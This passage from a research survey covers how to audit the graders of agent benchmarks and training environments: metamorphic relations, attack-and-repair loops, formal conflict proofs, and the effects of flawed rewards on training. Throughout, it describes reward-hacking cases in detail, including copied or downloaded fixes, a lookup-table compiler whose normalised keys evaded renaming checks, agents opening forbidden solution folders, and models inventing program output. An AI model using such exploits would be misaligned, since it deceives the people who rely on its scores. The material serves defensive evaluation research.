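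Like the test with empty answers, this check needs no pair of cases. It also needs no model and almost no computing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter, stopped without writing the required summary, and got full marks.

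Damaging good answers doesn't reliably find this flaw. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) corrupted one database change or one required answer in recorded τ-bench attempts that had passed, then resubmitted them. The grader correctly gave both kinds of damaged attempt a score of 0, but it accepted an attempt with no actions on 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

Those tasks aren't necessarily mistakes. When a customer asks for a refund on a nonrefundable ticket, the agent should leave the database unchanged. One remedy is to give each such task a twin in which the ticket is refundable, and to reward the agent only if it gets both right. Another, used in *Avalon-M1*, is to scale the credit for the trivial cases by the pass rate on the others. Suppose the correct output is an error in 75 of 100 tests. A program that always prints "error" passes none of the other 25, so it scores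 0. A program that passes 10 of the 25 and all 75 error cases scores 10 + 0.4 × 75 = 40.

Where scores are not simply pass or fail, the zero point matters. Some machine-learning tasks in the audit set it below what an agent gets by predicting the average every time, so that prediction scored highly. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) avoids this by measuring the raw score s that a set of uninformative answers would get, b, and the score that the correct answers would get, c. The final score is

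(s − b) / (c − b),

which is 0 for the uninformative answers and 1 for the correct ones.

Random answers are also worth trying, not just constant ones. An environment with cryptography tests asked the agent to judge each case valid or invalid. The reward was the share of valid cases the agent got right times the share of invalid cases it got right. An agent that always says "valid" gets zero, because it gets every invalid case wrong. But an agent that tosses a coin gets half of each kind right on average, which earns a quarter of the points. In a simulation, coin tossing would have scored about 12,200, while a partial but honest solution scored 1,500.

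The team's remedy for such tasks is Youden's J, which is p + q − 1. An agent that says "valid" with probability r, whatever the case, has p = r and q = 1 − r on average, so its expected score is zero. That average can easily rise above zero in practice, for example if the code turns negative scores into zeros. In a group with one valid case and one invalid case, coin tossing gives J = 1 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and −1 a quarter of the time, so replacing −1 with 0 raises the average to 0.25. Running the guesser through the real grading code is therefore safer than trusting the formula.

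Copying the question can also earn reward. In a chemistry environment, agents had to propose the ingredients for making a given molecule, and the grader measured how closely the proposal resembled the true ingredients. Submitting the molecule itself scored 0.67 because a molecule resembles its ingredients. Honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

### Solutions the agent can find

Changing the inputs rarely exposes the flaw when the agent can find a real solution. In about a fifth of the coding tasks in one public collection (519 of 2,698), the finished code was still in the repository. An agent that copies it submits correct code, so the grader should pass it. The grader will also still fail damaged copies of that code and accept harmless rewrites, as it should.

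If one source of the solution is removed, agents may use another. After the team cleaned the history of the repositories in OpenSWE, another public collection, agents in 24 of 66 attempts downloaded the fix or the original project from the web. Those attempts averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Searching a task's files for the reference solution would find many of the copies in the task, but not copies elsewhere.

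A relation can help if the tester changes the task so that the known solution becomes wrong, as the altered storms did for insurance. In a coding task, the tester might require a function to return an empty list where the original project raises an error, and change the hidden tests to match, so that a copied fix would fail. But somebody has to write the new requirement and tests, and an agent could still copy the fix and edit the one line that the new requirement affects. The tester could instead compare scores with and without access to the suspected source, as Cursor did for two coding benchmarks, but that needs a capable model.

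Programs that rely on existing software raise a similar problem. The audit found a server, supposedly written in Rust, that started another server written in Python. The tester could remove Python from the machine and require the program to behave as before. This would expose the fake server, but not one that bundles a copy of the Python software. The team concluded that whether a program is written from scratch depends on its source code and how it is built, so it checks those directly.

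### The compiler that looked up its answers

One environment in the audit already used a metamorphic relation, and an agent bypassed it. The task was to write a C compiler, and the agents could see a set of test programs. They also had gcc, an established compiler, because the task used it for the last steps of turning code into a finished program. An agent could run gcc on the test programs, store the results in a table, and submit a "compiler" that only looked them up.

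To catch such tables, the environment graded each compiler again on copies of the test programs with the variables and functions renamed and the spacing changed. These changes don't affect what a program does, so a real compiler should handle the copies just as well, but a table that matches only the exact original text will find no match.

One agent built a table of results that still worked on the altered programs. To make the key for each program, the agent deleted the comments and spacing and replaced every name with the same placeholder. The lines `int total = 5;` and `int sum=5;` have the same key because both become `int NAME=5;`. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. An agent that expected only the original programs would have had little reason to make keys this way, so this one had probably worked out roughly how the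 copies differed.

The trick works against any fixed set of harmless changes that the agent can undo. Let N(x) be the key for program x, and let h be one of the changes. If N(h(x)) = N(x), then

table[N(h(x))] = table[N(x)],

so the table gives the same result before and after the change, exactly as the relation requires. An invariance relation sorts inputs into groups that must get the same output, and a table needs only one entry for each group.

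Renaming worked better in the train puzzles because the answer there was a fixed rule, which could not adapt to the new names. A compiler reads the altered input, so it can undo the change before doing anything else.

The team then tried changes that the key did not ignore, such as writing numbers in another form, adding unnecessary brackets and adding statements that do nothing. With these changes, the share of programs missing from the table rose from 0 to 98.6 percent. But an agent that can delete spacing can learn to delete unnecessary brackets. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a paper on altering code to make security flaws harder for agents to find, reports that agents identify and undo fixed rewrites much more easily than rewrites taken from real repositories. Testers who must rely on rewrites should draw them from a large and varied collection.

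*SpecBench* (2026) describes a similar table that a coding agent built for another C compiler task. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Its key depended on the exact source text, so renaming one variable would have exposed it. The same relation can therefore be a good test for an agent that has never encountered it but a poor one for an agent whose reward has depended on it for thousands of attempts.

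According to *Avalon-M1*, the complete fix is to generate new test programs for every build, since a table can't contain programs that didn't exist when the agent made it. This is fairly easy here because the environment can run an established compiler for the correct results. The new programs should also combine features in new ways. One system in *SpecBench* passed every visible test by handling each feature separately, but passed only 35 percent of the hidden tests, which used several features together.

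When a task has no established program to supply the right results, a tester can make changes that should alter the output in a known way. For example, if a test program prints a total, the tester can make it print the total plus 17, and the output must rise by 17. An agent could write code to recognise this change too, but if the tester varies the number, the operation and its location, the agent will have to write more and more of a real compiler.

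### Two other training reports

Two other reports from 2026 describe some of the same problems, though in less detail. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters on coding, terminal and office tasks. In an early run, agents copied existing code in 12.33 percent of their attempts at one type of coding task. These attempts made up 42.84 percent of those that earned any reward, so much of what the model learned from was copying. As with the copied fixes in OpenSWE, altering the answers would not have revealed this.

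A relation could probably have caught their other main problem. In the office tasks, a language model helped grade each attempt, and it was too lenient about failed tool calls. One attempt got full marks even though the system had rejected 90 badly formatted calls in 144 turns. Two training steps later, all 256 office attempts in the batch contained rejected calls, and the average reward soon collapsed. A tester could take a successful attempt, break the format of the call that did the essential work, and leave the agent's closing message unchanged. The score should fall because the agent no longer completes the task.

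Zhang and colleagues needed several repairs. They first subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each badly formatted call, with a minimum reward of zero, so after ten such calls, further ones carried no penalty. The problem returned, and it returned again after they shortened the attempts. Finally, they ended any attempt with zero reward at its first badly formatted call, and training stayed stable for the next 100 steps. They kept the earlier repairs in place, so it is hard to say how much the last one helped by itself.

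IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes more checking before training. The team admits a coding task only if the reference solution passes and a solution that does nothing fails. This would exclude the τ-bench tasks that reward an empty attempt. It might not exclude the graphics task, because a driver that rejects every shader is not the same as a solution that does nothing. The team also uses a language model to look for leaked answers and for contradictions between the instructions, the reference solution and the grader.

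Both teams keep failures of the surrounding system out of the training signal, which avoids the false zeros in the audit. IQuest Research also keeps checking the agents' attempts afterwards, removes confirmed cheating from the training data, and uses each new case to tighten the environments.

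## How does it compare with other ways of auditing a grader?

Instead of using metamorphic relations, a team can look for flaws in a grader before training by having a language model attack it, alternating attacks with repairs, or trying to prove that the tests contradict the task description. Each approach tends to find flaws that the others miss, so the choice depends on cost and on which flaws the team worries about most.

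### Attacking the grader

Rajan had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each task comes with a bug report, the project's code, tests, and a human-written fix that serves as the reference solution. The attacker saw the report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the fix, then wrote up to three patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug. One patch returned the same text for every input of one type, because the test expected that text.

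A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the human fix. Patches that matched the fix, apart from spacing and comments, did not count as exploits. For the others, a model wrote a script that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both the patch and the fix. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the fix.

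Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passing patches for 14 of the 49 tasks, but in three of them only the real fix passed. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4 percent. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in an average of 57.8 percent of the tasks over three runs, and in 35 tasks at least once. The tests were the same every time, so the result depends on the attacker as well as the grader. A team whose attacker finds no exploits can't assume that a stronger model would also find none.

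Comparing patches with the fix mattered most when the attacker couldn't see the fix. In those runs, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing "exploits" (31 percent) were the correct fix. When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The opposite error is also possible, because a patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be a good solution. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the rates to 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5.

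Rajan also checked the data used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, which consists of 5,016 recorded attempts that had all passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches whose code differed from the reference solution, and 169 of them (19.4 percent) gave a different result on an input that the task described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9 percent of the 873). It judged 91 to have harmless differences, such as in order or format, and was unsure about 18. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. No person labelled any of the cases.

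Models that aren't asked to cheat submit wrong patches less often than the graders would allow. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, a single round of attacks found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks (8 percent). But when Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, the model reviews confirmed only 12 (0.9 percent) as wrong. Training can make such patches more common, because it rewards any exploit the model finds. This is one reason to keep auditing during training, as the *Avalon-M1* team did.

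Attacks also miss some flaws. An attacker looks for wrong answers that pass, so it won't discover that a grader rejects right ones. It can overlook loose tolerances too, like those in the scientific graders that the attacks failed to exploit but that accepted Rajan's altered outputs.

### Testing the repair

Once an attack succeeds, somebody has to write a new test that fails on the exploit and passes on the reference solution. In Rajan's experiment, 65 of the 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference solution, which is the 61.9 percent mentioned earlier. Some had ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path, and one required a function to do the opposite of what its documentation described.

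A language model then judged whether each test blocked its exploit. Rajan could settle 61 of the model's positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In the version of the experiment that didn't first try the tests on the reference solution, the model reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

A later version of the method ran every new test on both the reference patch and the wrong patch. It produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan eventually found in the SWE-agent-LM data. This check is a degradation relation with the exploit as the follow-up case, and it doesn't need a judge's opinion.

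### Attacking and repairing in rounds

Fixing a grader once often leaves other ways to cheat. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore repeat the process automatically in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They wanted to know whether a weaker model could prepare a grader for attacks by stronger ones.

They first separate the grader from the agent. In many environments, the tests run on the same machine the agent has been using, so it can tamper with them. Zeng and colleagues copy only a list of expected output files to a clean machine and run the grader there. They then repeat these steps for up to 15 rounds:

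1. An attacking model reads the grader's code and gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a repairing model changes the grader, the environment or the list of files.
3. A reviewer checks that the repair hasn't removed important tests or changed the task. Known honest solutions must still pass, and a new solver that hasn't seen the grader must still be able to complete the task.
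4. If the repair passes these checks, the next attack targets the repaired version. Otherwise the repairing model tries again.

The small model GPT-5.6-Luna attacked and repaired 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a command line. Three stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks, with three attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after hardening.

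| Model | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks with the grader's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 79.1 |

A model in training usually can't read the grader's code, so the first column of results is more realistic. But it gets far more than three attempts, and it learns from the reward which ones worked. The second column shows that Opus 5 could still cheat on 71.6 percent of the hardened tasks at least once in three attempts when it had the code.

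Separating the grader helped a great deal against attackers that couldn't read its code, cutting Opus 5's success rate from 69.9 to 30.1 percent before any repairs. When Opus 5 could read the code, separation cut the rate only from 99.3 to 96.1 percent, and repeated repairs produced most of the improvement. Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and making a single repair, which left Opus 5 with a success rate of 72.5 percent, compared with 63.1 percent after repeated repairs.

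Without the checks on honest work, Opus 5's honest success rate dropped to 71.2 percent, because many repairs blocked good solutions along with bad ones. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions, but its list omitted a file that a new, equally good solution needed. The new solver exposed the mistake. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the loop, also warns that overly strict repairs can block legitimate solutions unnoticed.

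However, the checks didn't always preserve honest work. On 155 automatically generated tasks from the SETA collection, Gemini's honest success rate fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent. On 53 tasks that require faster programs for graphics chips, Opus 5's attacks still succeeded in 81.1 percent of attempts when it had the hardened grader's code. In all of these experiments, GPT-5.6-Sol classified which successful attacks counted as cheating, so the attack rates depend partly on those classifications.

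### Proving that the tests contradict the task

A grader's requirements can also be wrong, so that an agent can earn the reward only by ignoring its instructions. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for such conflicts before any agent attempts the task.

One of their examples comes from Django, a library for building websites. Its date formatter should print every year with four digits, so year 1 should become 0001. The altered test expects 001. SpecGuard finds the conflict in four steps:

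1. An agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests. It writes the intended behaviour as a small program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Here the program adds zeros to the left of the year until there are four digits.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them. It records that the test formats year 1 and expects 001.
3. A third agent writes a connector that gives each test's input to the program from step 1 and compares the output with what the test expects. The program returns 0001, so this test fails.
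4. Lean checks a proof that the connector handles every translated test and that at least one fails.

Let Spec(f) mean that a program f behaves as the first translation requires, and Test(f) that it passes the translated tests. The proof then establishes

¬∃f [Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)],

meaning that no program can do both. If the connector can't represent a test, SpecGuard can return "inconclusive" instead. This is the right result when, for example, a task describes how to join matrices but the altered test concerns multiplying them.

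Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks with a planted conflict, and on the original versions of those tasks to measure false positives. The "detected" column includes certified conflicts, which have a complete proof, and conflicts where the Lean program merely disagreed with a test when it ran.

| Model | Detected | Certified | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False positives |
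|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |

A simpler method detected about as many conflicts. Five GPT-5.6 Sol judges read each task and its tests, then voted. They detected 60.2 percent of the conflicts, compared with 57.0 percent for SpecGuard using the same model, and had a lower false positive rate of 2.3 percent. But the judges cleared every conflicted task they missed, while SpecGuard marked most of those it missed as inconclusive. A team could have a person review the inconclusive tasks. Holding them all back along with the flagged tasks would stop about 92 percent of the conflicts, but also about 24 percent of the original tasks.

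When conflicts are rare, even a 6 percent false-positive rate can make most of SpecGuard's flags wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have a conflict. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, SpecGuard would flag about 29 of them and 57 of the 950 sound tasks, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. The measured rate may be too high, though, because the experiment treated every original task as sound, and some of the false positives could be real conflicts. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4 percent rejected correct solutions.

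Lean can check the proof, but not whether the translations are faithful. A manual review of 60 certificates found 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one case, the verdict was right but the proof didn't support it. The connector reported a failure without comparing anything with the test's expected result, so the proof would have succeeded whatever that result was. The connector also caused 69 percent of the 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, while the proof checker caused none.

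Real conflicts were harder for SpecGuard to detect than planted ones. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 real conflicts from recent software projects, and SpecGuard detected nine, eight of them with a proof. It wrongly found no conflict in one case and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

SpecGuard isn't designed to find tests that check too little. If the date tests included no year before 1000, a correct formatter and one that left out the leading zeros would both pass. Because the correct formatter passes, the tests don't contradict the description, and SpecGuard has no conflict to prove. Attacks and degradation relations are better suited to finding such gaps.

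A team with a reference solution can often find a conflict more easily by running the solution against the tests. For example, the correct date formatter prints 0001 and fails the altered test. SpecGuard is more useful when no reference solution exists, or when the solution and the tests share the same mistake.

### Changing a correct run

Metamorphic testing doesn't require an attacker, and many metamorphic relations don't require a reference solution. A tester can submit an answer twice or swap the hidden answer without knowing how to solve the task. But someone has to specify when the grade should change and when it should stay the same. Even for maths answers, Xin had to decide which kinds of rewrite each grader was supposed to handle, and published those decisions so that others could challenge them.

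Relations are particularly useful for finding unwanted side effects, which attacks tend to miss. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs by hand. Some edits left out part of the work or made it wrong, while others added a change nobody had requested. Both kinds of edits test degradation relations.

AppWorld is a set of simulated everyday apps. In one task, an agent must ask three coworkers to pay their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last payment request, so one coworker got two. The tests still passed because they matched requests to coworkers by name without counting the requests. In another group of tasks, the same edit added a song to a queue twice, and those tests passed too.

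Repeating the last action produced 39 passes in 48 tasks, but Abrich confirmed only 6 as errors. In the other 33, the app's records showed no additional change after the repeated action. Counting every pass as an error would have greatly exaggerated the problem, as it would have with the attackers that returned the correct fix. For the six real errors, an added test that counted the new records rejected every duplicate and still accepted every correct run.

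WorkArena, where agents fill in forms in business software, had a similar gap. A script in the web page records changes to fields the task didn't mention, but loading a new page can erase that record. When the grader ran only once, after the form was submitted, it accepted all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Grading after every field caught many such changes but still missed all eight runs in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last.

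An attacker trying to avoid the task would have little reason to look for these flaws, since the edited runs do everything the task asks. A run with the duplicate payment earns the same reward as a correct run, so checking for unusually high scores won't reveal it. Moving the grader to a separate machine doesn't help, because the agent never touches the grader.

The effect on training is less clear. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner payments, and their reward formulas would give the maximum score despite the duplicate. Agents sometimes repeat payments by accident. Of 249 older runs that made a payment request, 29 repeated it, although all 29 failed other tests or a test that counted the requests. The reward in the affected tasks would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates.

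Abrich read the graders' code before choosing the edits, which probably made the flaws easier to find. The only unrequested change tested in AppWorld was repeating the last action, so flaws involving other side effects could remain. Both graders handled missing and incorrect work well, rejecting 252 of 261 such runs. In the other nine, the result was still correct because the omitted field had the right value by default.

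### Comparing the costs

The automated methods are cheap compared with the tasks themselves, which usually cost hundreds of dollars or more each. Rajan spent $14.36 on model fees, or about 29 cents for each of the 49 tasks. That covered three rounds of attacks and the scripts that compared patches with the fix. Checking 400 attempts from a newer set of training data cost $2.51.

SpecGuard cost an average of 26 cents per task with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the five judges cost 84 cents. Repeated attack and repair cost $1.45 per task for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for the graphics programs. Zeng and colleagues left some model calls out of these figures, including those that reviewed the repairs, so the full cost was higher.

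The metamorphic tests by Xin and Abrich used no language models, and Xin's tests ran on five ordinary computers without graphics chips. Designing the tests probably took the most effort, but neither study reports how long it took. Ray's fuzzing and the checks in *Gaia2* also depend on somebody deciding which altered answers should fail.

Rajan illustrates the price of human work with SWE-bench Pro, whose maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. That is about 50 minutes per task, or $84 at $100 an hour. Even after this work, a single round of attacks found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

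Testing takes much less work per environment when a team can reuse its relations. If a tester spends five hours writing a double-submission test that works in 500 environments, that is 36 seconds per environment. A relation about one unusual accounting rule may apply to only one task. It therefore makes sense to run the general relations everywhere and write custom ones only for tasks where a mistake would matter most.

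### Could planted flaws settle the question?

These studies used different tasks and looked for different flaws, so we can't use their detection rates to tell which approach works best. Even a single audit is hard to check. Using results from 134 leaderboard submissions, Rajan found that models passed hackable tasks more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, by 28.6 percentage points. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all tasks where the attacker had written any passing patch, correct or not. Most of the gap arose because some tasks are easier to pass.

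A fairer test would plant known flaws and count how many each approach finds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) already shows how to plant them. It gives each planted exploit a rule that checks whether the agent used it, so no judge is needed. In a word-guessing game, for example, it hides the answer in a file and records an exploit whenever the agent opens that file.

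Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) apply the idea to 89 command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder with a note telling agents not to explore it, then record every access. GPT-5.6-Sol opened the files in 34.5 percent of tasks by default, and in 15.9 percent when the instructions warned it to avoid unintended solutions. The full experiment took 2,225 runs and cost about $2,500. Every recorded access is real, but an agent can still cheat in ways the records don't cover.

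Both studies measure how often models cheat, so they don't compare ways of auditing a grader. Using their environments unchanged would also make a comparison misleading. If an attacker copied the leaked solution, Rajan's method would classify the copy as the correct fix rather than an exploit. SpecGuard would find no conflict, because the leak doesn't change the tests or the description. A test that swaps the hidden answer would work only if its script opened the right folder.

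A fair comparison needs several kinds of fault. Researchers could start with carefully checked graders and make copies with one fault each, such as a loose tolerance, a leaked answer, a missing count or a test that contradicts the instructions. They should leave some copies unchanged to measure false alarms. Each planted fault also needs a witness, an example that the original and faulty graders treat differently, to prove that the fault can be found. Every auditing method should get the same information and budget, and the people who plant the faults shouldn't write the metamorphic relations.

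The overlap between methods matters, as well as how many flaws each one finds. Suppose attacks find 60 of 100 planted flaws and relations find 50, including 30 of the 40 that the attacks missed. Together they would find 90, so a team might gain more by adding relations than by running more attacks.

Several projects have done parts of this comparison. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) planted 10,303 faults in programs for graphics chips and found inputs that exposed 7,384 of them. The official grader of the KernelBench benchmark missed 16.9 percent of those 7,384. It missed 78.6 percent of precision faults but only 8.7 percent of ordinary arithmetic faults. The paper doesn't compare audit methods, but this gap means the choice of faults could easily determine which method appears best.

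*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares language models as auditors by counting how many of 12 confirmed defects in a science benchmark each one finds. But those defects came from the auditing process, so the comparison leaves out any flaws that every model missed.

Biyani and Dvijotham come closest to comparing methods on planted flaws, but they cover only one kind. Besides the judges, they compared SpecGuard with a method that writes the intended behaviour in Python instead of Lean. When both methods also received the original tests, the Python version detected 74.8 percent of the conflicts and SpecGuard detected 73.9 percent, at almost the same cost. The proofs made the results easier to verify but did not increase the number of conflicts found.

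As future work, Abrich proposes planting loopholes in fresh copies of graders. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested all four approaches on the same set of planted flaws. The table gives a provisional comparison based on the separate studies.

| Approach | What it needs | What it finds well | What it tends to miss | Reported cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, then compare with the reference solution | A capable model and a reference solution | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that fail, loose tolerances and side effects | About $0.29 in model fees (Rajan) |
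| Attack and repair in rounds | Models, honest solutions and a separate machine for grading | Ways to earn the reward without doing the task | Side effects and exploits beyond the attacker's ability | $1.45 to $4.42, excluding some model calls (Zeng and colleagues) |
| Prove a conflict with SpecGuard | A clear, trustworthy description and a faithful translation | Tests that contradict the description | Tests that check too little | $0.26 with GPT-5.6 Sol (Biyani and Dvijotham) |
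| Metamorphic relations | Someone to state the relations, and often some correct answers or runs | Loose tolerances, rejected rewrites, leaks and side effects | Flaws that no relation covers | No model fees; design time not reported (Xin, Abrich) |

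## Do flaws found before training change what a model learns?

A violation proves that a grader can give a wrong score, but the model may not learn to exploit the mistake during training. Flawed graders have barely reduced language models' performance in some experiments and ruined it in others. The effect depends largely on whether the errors are random, whether the model can already produce the wrong answers that pass, how many tasks accept the same wrong answer, and how capable the model is.

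### A weak test suite that did little harm

MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+ later added about 105 tests per exercise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 of the exercises. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. The training was otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps for each version. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its pass mark before collecting any data.

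On 292 exercises not used in training, the model trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 percentage points better. The 95 percent upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a harmless effect. But training added only about 2 points, so losing 0.75 points would remove about a third of the benefit.

The weak tests did inflate the training reward by 8.37 points. About 15 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and a review of all 2,821 failing programs found real bugs in 48 percent. Many of the others were acceptable but failed because the extra tests were faulty.

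An audit before training predicted which exercises would have the most of these false accepts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. Exercises with a higher share tended to have more false accepts during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For two other small models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70.

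The share of false accepts was near its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow. It also didn't grow in 800-step runs with the other two models, although the test could easily have missed a slow rise in one of them. The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong programs, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. These results come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters working on short exercises.

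### Random errors mostly slow learning

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on MBPP and deliberately corrupted its rewards. Each time an exercise came up, the model wrote a group of programs, and with probability p the researchers reversed every test result for that group. With p up to 20 percent, the model's average score on 90 other exercises stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached with correct rewards. At 30 percent it lost about 2 points, and at 40 percent it lost much more. The estimates are rough, and at 20 percent the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

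The training algorithm, GRPO, explains why so much noise did so little damage. It gives each program an advantage A, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Programs with a positive advantage become more likely. Reversing all the results turns A into −A, so the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2 this is 0.6A, which still favours the right programs, only more weakly.

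Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for random errors on individual answers. In their analysis, the outcome also depends on Youden's J, the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a grader accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, J is 0.5 and the model should still learn the task, though more slowly. If J is negative, training makes the model worse. Their experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same switch from improvement to decline at J = 0.

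The flaws that metamorphic tests find are usually not random in this way. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error never averages out. Plesner and colleagues also tried using a language model as a grader to predict the test results. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the best score fell from 90.0 to 70.4, and with a 30-billion-parameter one it fell to 87.1. Each grader was used in only one training run, and the two differed in both accuracy and the kinds of mistakes they made.

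### Repeated errors can stop or reverse learning

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted repeatable errors in a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct grader, their two models improved from about 20 to about 90 percent correct in 500 training steps.

Repeated false rejects only delayed learning. Even when the grader rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Repeated false accepts were worse. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, almost every attempt earned the reward by about step 50, and the model stopped improving well short of its potential.

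The researchers also made the grader accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so its accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program and invent the program's output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

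A grader's error rate didn't predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse. A likely reason is that the reward pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. A tester who finds a loose tolerance should therefore record which wrong answers pass as well as how many.

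Arunkumar and colleagues measured this kind of damage by scoring every training attempt with both a flawed grader and an exact one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps to explain access decisions. Its score from the exact grader on new policies started at 0.731. That score rose to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs trained with the exact grader, but fell to 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs trained with a flawed grader that ignores irrelevant features. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and at the end of the first of these flawed-grader runs, its score from the flawed grader was 0.940.

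The grader that checked only the decision word did less damage, even though it had ranked pairs of explanations no better than chance before training. It gave almost every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps and finished at 0.714. A grader with one outdated rule did no measurable harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

Across the original runs, Arunkumar and colleagues found that damage grew with the rate at which a grader preferred the worse explanation, multiplied by the share of steps that affected the model. When that product was equal, graders that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. In a second software set-up, the padding flaw did less damage, between 0.017 and 0.096 points compared with 0.218 in the original, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

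### When reward rises and correctness falls

Reward can rise while correctness falls if a growing share of the accepted answers is wrong. Let p now be the share of all answers that the grader accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50 to 70 percent while q rises from 30 to 60 percent. The reward rises, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 percent to 0.7 × 0.4 = 28 percent.

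Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition. Correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the grader accepts more answers. In one simulation, correctness rose throughout when q started at 10 percent, rose and then fell when q started at 30 percent, and fell from the beginning when q started at 50 percent.

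They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right only in those two places. The researchers had first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures. After 20 rounds of training with the grader, it accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

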